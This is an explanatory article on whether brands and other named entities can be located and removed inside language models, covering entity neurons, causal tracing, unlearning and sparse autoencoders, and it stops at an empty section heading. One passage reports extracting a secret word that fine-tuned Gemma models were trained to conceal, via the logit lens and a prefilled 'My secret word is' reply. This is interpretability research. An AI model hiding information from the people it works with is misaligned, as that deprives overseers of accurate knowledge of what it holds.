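# Locating and suppressing brands and named entities inside language models

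## What would it mean to remove a brand from a language model?

A language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write replies by running a language model repeatedly, adding a word or part of a word each time. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text that frequently mention companies, products, people and places, so a trained model can complete "The sportswear company Nike has its headquarters in the state of" with "Oregon". The model computes the answer from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than looking it up in a database.

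Researchers use "named entity" for any particular person, place, organisation, product or work that has a name, so a brand is one kind of named entity. A language model has no database row for a brand that an engineer could delete. Removing "Nike" could mean removing any of four things: the four-letter string, the link between that string and the company rather than the Greek goddess, the facts the model holds about the company, or any tendency to recommend its shoes to someone who asks what to buy. An engineer could in principle remove one of these and leave the others mostly intact, so "we removed Nike" means very little unless the engineer specifies which one.

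### The path of a name through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A common name may be a single token, while a rare one is usually split into several. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers, typically thousands long. At this stage "Nike" gets the same vector in a sentence about shoes as in one about Greek religion.

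The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, organise their whole account of the architecture around it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer makes two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

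x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. At the token "Nike" it can bring in "sportswear company" from the words before, which settles that the sentence is not about the goddess. The MLP block, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of MLP neurons, and each neuron is a pair of vectors. The first vector detects a pattern: the network takes its dot product with the residual stream and passes the result through a non-linear function, which yields a single number, the neuron's activation n. The second vector, w, is what the neuron writes back, scaled by that activation. The block's output is a plain sum:

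MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

An early neuron that detects "Nike" can therefore add a vector that later layers use to retrieve what the model has learned about the company. Attention then carries the relevant part to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The model multiplies the final vector there by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If these steps work correctly, "Oregon" gets the highest probability.

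Since the components only add to the stream, the prediction can be broken down into their individual contributions. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this property critical for this kind of analysis. It is also why it makes sense to look for a brand's contribution.

A direction is a line in the model's vector space along which one property varies, and a feature is a direction that tracks something a person can recognise, such as "this is about sportswear" or perhaps "this is Nike". If d is a direction of length one, the dot product x·d measures how strongly the feature is present in x. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting a neuron's activation to zero or to its average. To ablate a direction, one replaces x with x − (x·d)d, which projects d out of the stream so that the next layer receives nothing along d.

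### Why one neuron responds to several things

Most neurons in a language model do not stand for one thing, so removing Nike is not as simple as finding a Nike neuron and switching it off. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

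A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, but a plane can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along the other two directions gives −0.5 each. A non-linear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes both false readings. But if two features are present together, they interfere, and each measures 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Brand names fit this description well, since most sentences mention no brand.

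A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost perpendicular. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, removing one brand's direction also weakens others. Suppose the directions for Nike and Adidas are unit vectors with a dot product of c. Projecting out Nike lowers the reading for Adidas from 1 to 1 − c². The loss is an unnoticeable 1% when c is 0.1, but 25% when c is 0.5. If related brands lie in similar directions, as seems likely, removing a brand affects its closest competitors most.

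Superposition affects single neurons in the same way. A neuron detects a direction, so it activates on any feature that overlaps enough with that direction, even an unrelated one. To undo this mixing, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### String, recognition, facts, preference

No experiment has removed all four from one model for Nike. The best evidence that the four are separable comes from work on people and common nouns, with one result on Nike itself.

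The string is the easiest to remove. In late 2024 ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to print certain names, among them David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Willison (2024), a software developer, noted that the block affected only the consumer apps. OpenAI's programming interface still returned the names, so the block sat outside the model. It was also crude, because it applied to everyone who shared a blocked name. Several people are called David Mayer, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and OpenAI said that a tool had flagged that name by mistake, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name*. The same filter on "Nike" would also block mentions of the goddess, and would miss a recommendation of "the Oregon firm with the swoosh".

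Training can also teach a model to avoid a string. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play the party game Taboo, each giving hints about one secret noun without ever stating it. None of the 20 revealed its word when asked directly. But a second model that read the hints guessed the word at least once in ten tries for 95% of them. The researchers also found the word inside the models by applying the unembedding matrix to a middle-to-late layer instead of the last one, a technique called the "logit lens". For 75% of the models, the secret was among the top five candidates on at least one of ten prompts. After three turns of play, starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" also got 70% of them to state the word.

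Recognition is the step from a string to the particular thing it names. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for entity cells, MLP neurons that respond selectively to one named entity, and had their clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model. They found the same neuron for Barack Obama under most misspellings of his name, and the same neuron for Paris across languages, which would be unlikely if the neurons only detected letter sequences. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, a score for recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996 and the model still wrote fluently. They also replaced the name with "X" and switched on the entity's neuron at that position. The correct answer was then among the model's top five next tokens for 63% of the questions that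 it could answer with the name in place, against 2% with the wrong neuron. The model could therefore recognize an entity without seeing its name, though the researchers raised the 63% figure by picking the best activation strength for each entity.

It is unclear how far this applies to brands. The 200 entities include six organisations, and the closest to a consumer brand are a football club and some rock bands. The football club, Atlético de Madrid, has the same top neuron as the city of Madrid, perhaps because the method reads activations at the last token of a name. A company named after a place, a fruit or a river could likewise share a neuron with its namesake.

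A model can stop recognizing a brand without losing the facts about it. Yona and colleagues think of entity cells as access points to knowledge spread over the rest of the network, so a model without its Nike cell may still contain the company's connection to Oregon, its swoosh and its founders' names, but be unable to reach them from the word "Nike". A description that never uses the name might still retrieve them.

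A model's facts about an entity can be changed while it still recognizes the entity. In a single trial, Yona and colleagues computed a small vector to add at Obama's name so that the model would name a different spouse, with a penalty for disturbing six other facts, such as his birthplace and party. The equivalent for Nike would change who founded it but not where it is headquartered. The distinction between recognition and factual knowledge blurs if every fact about Nike is removed, because recognition would then amount to little more than treating "Nike" and "Nike, Inc." as the same unknown thing.

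Preference here means only the model's readiness to recommend the brand. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models. Most answered "Nike" when asked to name a running shoe brand, but the most common recommendation was Brooks. Nothing had been removed from these models, yet they could recognise Nike and still recommend another brand. Experiments on recommendations rarely separate recognition from preference this clearly. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) acknowledge that their measure of brand identity combines name recognition with everything the model has learned about a brand's products, endorsements and reputation.

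### Why anyone would want this

People who ask for removal want different things removed, often without saying which. Someone who wants impartial product advice wants the model's brand preference removed. Chu and Hou found that well-known brands win almost every time when products are otherwise identical, and a shopper would want that advantage gone without losing accurate product details, such as which sole a shoe has. A company that doesn't want its website chatbot to mention competitors mainly needs to keep their names out of the output, and a filter may be enough.

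Individuals have legal grounds for removal that brands lack, because European data protection law covers people. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI invites requests and weighs each against freedom of expression and the public interest. It offers to stop information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but makes no promise about the weights. Some complaints concern false claims that the model generated. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) describes a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering two of his children, mixing the invention with details that resembled his real life. The privacy group noyb filed his complaint in March 2025, and it is now with Ireland's regulator. Because ChatGPT made up the accusation, there may be no stored item that could be deleted to satisfy him.

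Copyright holders may want a protected character removed from a model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists copyright and privacy among the main reasons for "unlearning", which means making a trained model forget something. It describes forgetting an entity as much harder than forgetting a passage of text, because entities are connected to one another. Deleting a character's name would not help the copyright holder much if the model can still write the character under another name.

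Financial analysts may want a model to score a headline without using what it has learned about the company. When the headline is old, the model may draw on what it has read about the firm's later fortunes. This look-ahead bias makes a trading strategy look better in a historical test than it could have been at the time. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried to avoid it by replacing company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) measured bias toward particular firms by scoring the same sentence with and without the company's name.

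Masking removes useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o-mini predict credit downgrades from conference calls held after the model's training data ends, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. The original transcripts still gave better predictions than the masked ones. In their example, news of 10,000 layoffs is ominous from a struggling retailer but may be reassuring from a profitable technology firm, and masking hides which kind of firm is reporting them. More than half of the loss arose where the model cited the same passage in both versions but rated its risk differently. The analyst therefore wants to remove what the model learned about the firm's later outcomes but keep what it learned about the kind of firm it is.

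### Changes at runtime and changes to the weights

Masking a prompt, filtering a reply and multiplying an activation by −3 all happen while the model runs. They leave the weights unchanged, and whoever operates the model can turn them off for one user or for everyone. A change to the weights persists and is included in every copy of the file. The difference is important for a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out a runtime change.

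The cleanest way to remove a brand would be to retrain the model from scratch on text that never mentions it. Qiu and colleagues treat such a retrained model as the ideal that unlearning tries to approximate, but consider retraining too expensive to be practical. Edits to the weights that avoid retraining may remove less than they seem to. In an MLP block, a neuron contributes its activation n times its output weights w, so multiplying n by −3 every time the model runs gives the same result as multiplying w by −3 once and saving the file. The second change is permanent, but it deletes no more than the first, because the neuron still detects Nike and the other layers still hold whatever they held about it.

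*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the outputs, and argues that neither guarantees the other. Suppression always lets some of the information through, and a model may still produce information that has been removed, because these models generalise beyond their training data. For example, a model that had never seen the word "Nike" could still produce it if asked for a sportswear company named after the Greek goddess of victory.

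## Where in the network does a model recognise a name?

To switch off a brand inside a model, rather than filter it out of the replies, an engineer has to choose which layers, neurons or features to change. Researchers call the search for them localisation. Most localisation experiments damage or replace one part of the computation and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

These experiments point to roughly the same order of events. The early layers combine the pieces of a name into a representation of the entity, the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers add what the model has learned about it, and attention in later layers carries the requested fact to the end of the prompt. The results differ on how concentrated recognition is, which affects whether changing one neuron could remove a brand such as Nike. In one model, researchers found single early neurons that seem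 to control recognition for most of the entities they tried. Another team looked for the point at which an entity's representation is complete and found none.

### From word pieces to a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two older models, GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), process prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple". It uses about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which that model completed correctly.

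A name that spans several tokens starts out as several separate vectors. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the name's last token is the only one of its tokens that can combine all the pieces. Several studies that Yona and colleagues build on found that early layers combine these pieces into meaningful units. Geva's team tested the last token's importance by letting the end of the prompt attend to only one token of the name. The prediction usually stayed the same if this was the last token. Otherwise, the probability of the right answer typically fell by 50% to 100%. The model's information about a name such as Beats Music therefore collects at the last token, "Music".

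Geva and colleagues used the logit lens, which turns an internal vector into a ranking of words, to see what information collects there. For "iPod Classic" in GPT-2 XL, the top words at layer 25 included product words such as "Edition", "Mini" and "speakers". By layer 35 they included "Apple", "Bluetooth" and "iPhone", none of which appear in the name. For "Chromecast" in GPT-J, they included "HDMI", "Google" and "Android". The researchers then took the top 50 words for every entity in the sample and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Averaging the name's raw token embeddings gave only 4% in GPT-2 XL, so the layers must add most of this knowledge.

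Early MLP blocks add most of the information related to a name. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero at the name's last token reduced the share of related words by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Many of the neurons that contribute most relate to a category rather than a specific brand. For the Acura ILX, a compact car, one of the dominant neurons in GPT-2 XL is in layer 19 and promotes "Highway", "truck" and "automobile". For Beats Music, a neuron in layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod" and "software". Switching off the car neuron would probably make the model vaguer about every car without removing what distinguishes an Acura from a Honda, which would be encoded elsewhere.

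The end of the prompt takes in the relation ("owned by") first and the entity later. In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the name lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the top word in the output of at least one attention layer was already the final answer, compared with 31% for MLP blocks. Attention does more than copy the most prominent word from the name's vector, where the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average.

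Some of the links between entities and facts are stored in the weights of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple", "Macintosh" and "MacBook". Among cases where attention had produced the answer, Geva's team found a head with the right link in 30% for GPT-2 XL and 39% for GPT-J. Removing Apple from every MLP block could therefore leave some of its product links in the attention heads.

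Other heads, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls "relation heads", attend to the relation rather than the name and promote typical answers whatever the entity is, though perhaps less cleanly in larger models. If the prompt asks which state Nike has its headquarters in, such a head would promote the names of states even if the model had lost all information about Nike. A model that no longer recognises Nike may therefore still guess "Oregon" now and then, so a test of removal should compare its answers with its guesses about a company that does not exist.

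### Why tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

The best-known method of localisation is slightly older. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called it causal tracing. It takes three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally and the researcher saves every internal vector.
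2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the name, so that the model loses track of what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts back one saved vector, at one layer and one token.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the restored run, that vector carried the information:

effect = P(answer with noise and one clean vector) − P(answer with noise)

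*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same landmark. Noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring a vector could raise it by a large amount.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention output recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about an entity while the model processes the last token of its name. They then successfully rewrote individual facts by editing just one of these blocks, for instance to associate the Space Needle with Paris. These results suggest treating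 a brand the same way, by tracing where the model holds it and editing there.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether editing that layer would work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each at nine layers, and checked whether edits worked better where the trace was stronger. At layer 6, the default layer for editing this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse where the trace was stronger. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

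The editing method behind these numbers scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to predict. But when the team repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, for which the choice of layer explained much less, tracing still never accounted for more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. One of those goals was erasing a fact, which is the closest of them to removing a brand.

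Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing measures where information passes through the network, but an engineer who wants to change the model's answers needs to know where an intervention works best.

The experiment used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it tested whole layers rather than single neurons. Larger models may behave differently. The result is still a reason to be careful with claims to have found where a model stores a brand, because an edit may succeed in a layer that never held the fact.

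### A whole name in one vector

A brand would be easier to target if the model had one compact representation of it. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether a single vector identifies a whole name. They took the vector at the name's last token, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and fed it into a fresh run of the model together with a "task vector", a learned prompt that makes the model write out the name. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the name exactly.

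The best models, all under 7 billion parameters, reproduced up to 65% of the names from that one vector. The success rate for random three-token strings from the same texts, used as a control, was 9%. When the model could also see the original sentence and only had to copy the right words, the rates were 93% for names and 19% for random strings. The 19% is surprisingly low, since copying three tokens should be trivial. Language models seem to handle names as units, unlike arbitrary stretches of text.

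Names were easiest to recover from the middle layers. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the average of the raw embeddings of a name's tokens recovered 51% of names, and the last token's vector in a middle layer recovered 64%. The middle-layer vector must therefore hold more than the word pieces. How often a name occurs in the Pile, a large public training set, mattered more for recovery than how many tokens it has. On this evidence, a model probably has a compact representation of Coca-Cola, but for a small regional brand it may have little more than word pieces and rely on attention to retrieve information from the name's tokens in the prompt.

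In one error, the model turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", the newer name of the same city, so it had evidently retained the entity but not the exact string. In another, it turned "Alba Berlin", a basketball club, into "Berlin". The names came from a standard collection of labelled text, but Morand and colleagues ignored the labels that separate companies from people and places, so there is no separate score for companies.

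Their method can also show what a model associates with a description. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the vector at "Lights" still decodes as "City of Lights" at layer 21 of Phi-2's 32 layers, and as "Paris" at layer 26. This is one example, but if models generally link descriptions to entities this late, a change to the early layers that stops a model from recognising the word "Nike" might not stop it from identifying the company from "the Oregon firm with the swoosh".

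Finally, the researchers looked for the place where an entity's representation is complete. They set the output of one attention or MLP block at a time to zero and measured how much the resulting vector changed. Apart from the first layer, no single block made a noticeable difference. They concluded that the model builds the representation gradually, with many overlapping contributions. If so, a brand such as Nike is less likely to have a single neuron that represents it.

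### Single neurons for single entities

Yona and colleagues nevertheless looked for such neurons. They took 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, a set of questions built on Wikidata, and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" or "The role of Barack Obama". They recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with almost 19,000 neurons each, so each entity has about 530,000 candidate neurons.

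Some neurons are always more active than others, which makes the raw activations hard to compare. The team therefore converted each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

S = mean(z)² / std(z)

Suppose one neuron has z-scores of 8, 9, 10 and 9 on four prompts about Nike. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so S is 9² / 0.707, or about 115. Another neuron has z-scores of 12, 2, 15 and 1. It peaks higher, but its mean is 7.5 and its standard deviation is 6.1, so S is about 9. The score favours a neuron that responds strongly to Nike whatever the prompt asks about it. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell.

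The score does not measure whether the neuron also responds to other things, so a neuron that fired at every company name could score well. Most of the 200 entities had a top neuron that no other entity shared, which is somewhat reassuring.

For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, even though the method ranks neurons across all 28 layers. The two exceptions are "Power", in layer 22, and "Saw", in layer 27. Both titles are also ordinary words, and a prompt such as "The origin of Power" doesn't indicate that Power is a television series. Shell, Gap and Target would pose the same problem. The method can still work for such names. For the films *Frozen* and *Cars*, it found neurons in early layers that passed the later tests, although those neurons may respond to the words rather than the films.

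The researchers next tested whether changing the neurons' activations affects recall. In the Obama test, they multiplied one neuron's activation by −3 and scored recall relative to the model's answers about names it had never seen. Obama's score fell to 0.123, which means the model's answers about him were almost like those about an unknown name. In a similar test of all 200 neurons, changing the activation substantially reduced recall of the neuron's own entity in 131 cases without destabilising the model.

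The success rate was 54% for people, 68% for places and 70% for a mixed group of mostly films and television series. Four of the six organisations passed. Some famous names failed, including George Washington, Mark Twain, California and Italy.

A neuron that can break recall might still be unable to produce it, so the team also ran the test with "X" in place of the name. They set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities, then turned up the neuron. Even with the name visible, the model could answer only 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed. Turning up the neuron recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. The average vector alone recovered 1.8%, no more than it did with the wrong neuron. Turning up five neurons instead of one increased the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

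The evidence that these neurons respond to more than spelling comes from one entity for each kind of variation. The Obama neuron responds to misspellings of his name, the Paris neuron to the city's name in other languages, and a single neuron to both "FBI" and the agency's full name. If a Coca-Cola neuron behaved the same way, suppressing it would also affect "Coke" and the brand's Chinese name, which a filter for the string "Coca-Cola" would miss.

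Further training to follow instructions mostly leaves the neurons in place, which matters because companies usually deploy models trained this way. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities had the same top neuron as before this training, and 123 neurons passed the ablation test.

### How far the entity-cell result reaches

The ranking is probably the weakest part of the method. Yona and colleagues report using only two prompts per entity, and a standard deviation computed from two numbers can be tiny by chance. A neuron with z-scores of 2.00 and 2.01 hardly responds to Nike, but its S is about 800, far above the steady neuron's 115. Such coincidences are likely among 530,000 neurons. The ablation test should catch most of them, so some of the 69 failures may be entities with a useful neuron that the ranking missed.

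The ablation test also does more than remove a neuron's contribution, which setting its activation to zero would do. It multiplies the activation by −3, which reverses the contribution and triples its size. This could overwhelm other neurons that carry the same information. The Obama result therefore shows that changing one neuron can block access to information about Obama, but not that the model depends on that neuron alone.

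Entity cells may be compatible with the finding by Morand's team that no single block matters. The team studied different models and set contributions to zero rather than reversing them. They also measured the similarity of whole vectors, which would barely change if one small component were lost, even a crucial one. Both results could hold if a model has several redundant routes to an entity and one neuron strongly influences all of them. Changing that neuron would then be enough to suppress a brand while the model runs, but it would not remove the knowledge.

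The 63.3% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. For each entity, the team tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from the average, and kept the best. They acknowledge that a single fixed strength would be a fairer test. They also checked only the first token of each answer, so a model that began correctly and then went wrong would still have passed. The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is too wide for these choices to explain easily, but users of the method should expect a result below 63.3%.

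A bigger problem is that the result does not transfer well to other models. The same team ran the procedure on four models from other developers, with these results:

| Model | Neurons that passed the ablation test, of 200 | Of those, entities whose facts returned when the team activated their neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
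| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In these four models, the top neurons also tend to be deeper in the network and spread over a wider range of layers. OLMo scores fairly well in the last column, but suppressing a neuron there also hurt performance on the control entity, so the effect was less selective. In Llama and Mistral, reversing a neuron could disrupt recall of 40 entities, but activating neurons restored recall of only five. Even Qwen3-8B gave weaker results than Qwen2.5, an older model from the same developer. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so the researchers also reported a cleaner one between London and Paris.

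Yona and colleagues suggest differences in training data might explain the gap. The other models may also represent each entity across a group of neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. Either way, an engineer cannot assume that a given model has a single neuron for Nike just because Qwen2.5-7B has one for Obama.

Even within Qwen2.5-7B, some entities share a neuron, including Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Japan and the Empire of Japan both passed the ablation test, so a pass evidently does not guarantee that suppressing one entity will leave closely related ones unaffected. The names in each pair end in the same word, as one would expect if the last token causes the sharing. But Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, so a shared ending does not always lead to a shared neuron, and an engineer would have to check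 each brand separately.

None of the six organisations is an ordinary consumer brand, so the closest commercial names in any number are film and television franchises, which also sell merchandise under a protected name. *Star Wars*, *Toy Story* and *Scooby-Doo* passed the ablation test, while *Iron Man*, *The Matrix* and *Doctor Who* failed it. Very famous brands are unlikely to behave very differently, so it is reasonable to guess that more than half of them have a usable cell in Qwen2.5-7B. Lesser-known brands are probably less likely to have one, because all 200 entities were popular and rare names seem to have less compact representations.

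### Searching the weights for company knowledge

One localisation study, *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues, 2024), did use companies. The project, at the financial data company Bloomberg, aimed to find knowledge without running the model. Earlier work had suggested that the vectors inside MLP neurons occupy roughly the same space as token embeddings. If so, a researcher can take the embedding of a word such as "CEO" and pick the neurons whose pattern-detecting vectors are most similar to it, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

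The team then set the matching neurons to zero and asked the model to name the chief executives of 500 companies in the S&P 500 share index. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, removing the closest 2% of neurons left accuracy at 7% on chief executives and 100% on a control task about national capitals. Removing a random 2% left accuracy on chief executives at 87%. The method also worked on models from 355 million to 176 billion parameters, though in some cases it was less selective. In GPT-NeoX-20B, accuracy fell to 14% on chief executives but also to 71% on capitals.

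Two per cent of this model is roughly 10,000 neurons, a far less precise target than one entity cell. The matching neurons were most common in the first and last layers, with another peak between layers 5 and 10 of 32, which is consistent with early processing followed by later retrieval. Questions about capitals are a narrow control, however, because a model can presumably answer a few of them and still have lost a lot of its other abilities. In a separate test, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues removed about 1% of the units in OPT-6.7B, those closest to a set of toxic words. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 8.6 to 64.

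The main limitation for removing a single brand is that searching for "CEO" finds neurons for a relation shared by many companies. Zeroing those neurons erases the model's association between Nike and its CEO, but also the same association for Adidas and hundreds of other companies. The researchers did not search for an individual company. A search for "Nike" would take little compute, but it would start from an embedding that the company shares with the goddess, and many other brand names would require averaging the embeddings of several word pieces. The method also needs adapting for Llama and other models whose MLP blocks contain an extra set of weights.

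## Can a sparse autoencoder isolate one brand?

The search for entity cells worked well in only one of five models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for directions, which can combine many neurons, so it may find an entity that has no cell of its own. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared a random sample of SAE features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

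Public SAEs contain features that seem to track a single brand, including one for Coca-Cola. It is much less certain that such a feature captures everything the model associates with the brand, or that it captures nothing else. Research on cities, first names and coffee gives several reasons for doubt.

### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE is a small network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Suppose x is the residual stream at the last token of "Coca-Cola". The encoder computes one number for each feature:

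f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is the pattern that feature i detects, b_i shifts the threshold at which it fires, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the features that fired:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the detecting patterns, directions and thresholds to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

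The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so the SAE learns to use few of them at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Templeton's team used this version. Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity differently, for example by keeping only the 64 largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

Ideally, a sparse autoencoder would decompose the activation vector at "Coca-Cola" into 9 units of a Coca-Cola feature, 4 of "soft drink" and 2 of "American company", with tens of thousands of other features at zero. But the training loss has no term for brands, so a brand gets its own feature only if that feature helps reconstruct the activations with few active features.

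SAEs also reconstruct activations incompletely. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some information about a brand may be in the part the SAE does not reconstruct, and removing features would not remove that information.

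### Labels and what they are worth

A new feature is identified only by a number, such as 10019. To describe it, researchers usually start by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly. A language model then writes a short description based on these passages. Researchers can also apply the logit lens to the feature's direction, and the highest-ranking tokens are the ones the feature promotes.

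Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, has pages for these three:

| Feature | Automated description | Promoted tokens include | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 21, feature 10019 | Coca-Cola and its branding, products and market presence | "-Cola", "cola", "Coke" | 0.010% of tokens |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1, feature 596 | Mentions of Pepsi and Coca-Cola | "Cola", "Pepsi", "Coke" | 0.004% of tokens |
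| GPT-2 small, layer 2, feature 51 | The word "brand", or brand names | "brand", "ishing", "enburg", "loyalty" | 0.016% of tokens |

The Llama feature is the best candidate for a single-brand feature. Its description matches its top tokens, although it also promotes fragments such as "alach" and "zag" almost as strongly as "Coke".

The GPT-2 cola feature fired about 125 times in the roughly 3.1 million tokens of text behind its Neuronpedia page, a rate of 0.004%. On that page, GPT-4o-mini described the feature as mentions of Pepsi and Coca-Cola, while the older GPT-3.5 described it as popular brands in general, especially of food and drink. The feature also promotes "xon" and "Mobil", perhaps from ExxonMobil, which would fit the broader description. Switching it off would probably affect what the model writes about both cola companies, and possibly about others.

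The "brand" feature seems to respond to the letters "brand" rather than the concept. Neuronpedia shows that it promotes "ishing" and "enburg", the endings of "brandishing" and "Brandenburg". One of its three automated descriptions mentions brand names, but nothing in its promoted tokens suggests that it would fire on "Nike". Suppressing it is unlikely to stop brand names from affecting a model's output.

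All of these descriptions are automated, and none is a causal test. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a description based on passages shows when a feature fires, but not what would change without it. Promoted tokens are closer to a feature's effect because they come from the weights. But Liu and Deng found that in Llama-3.1-8B, describing features by their promoted tokens works mainly in later layers. Early features mostly recognise input tokens, and few promote a coherent set of output tokens.

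A plausible description is also easy to get. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an SAE at random values and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The survey also describes an older study in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a given direction in the language model BERT. They found a pattern for 82% of random directions and 80% of neurons.

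### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

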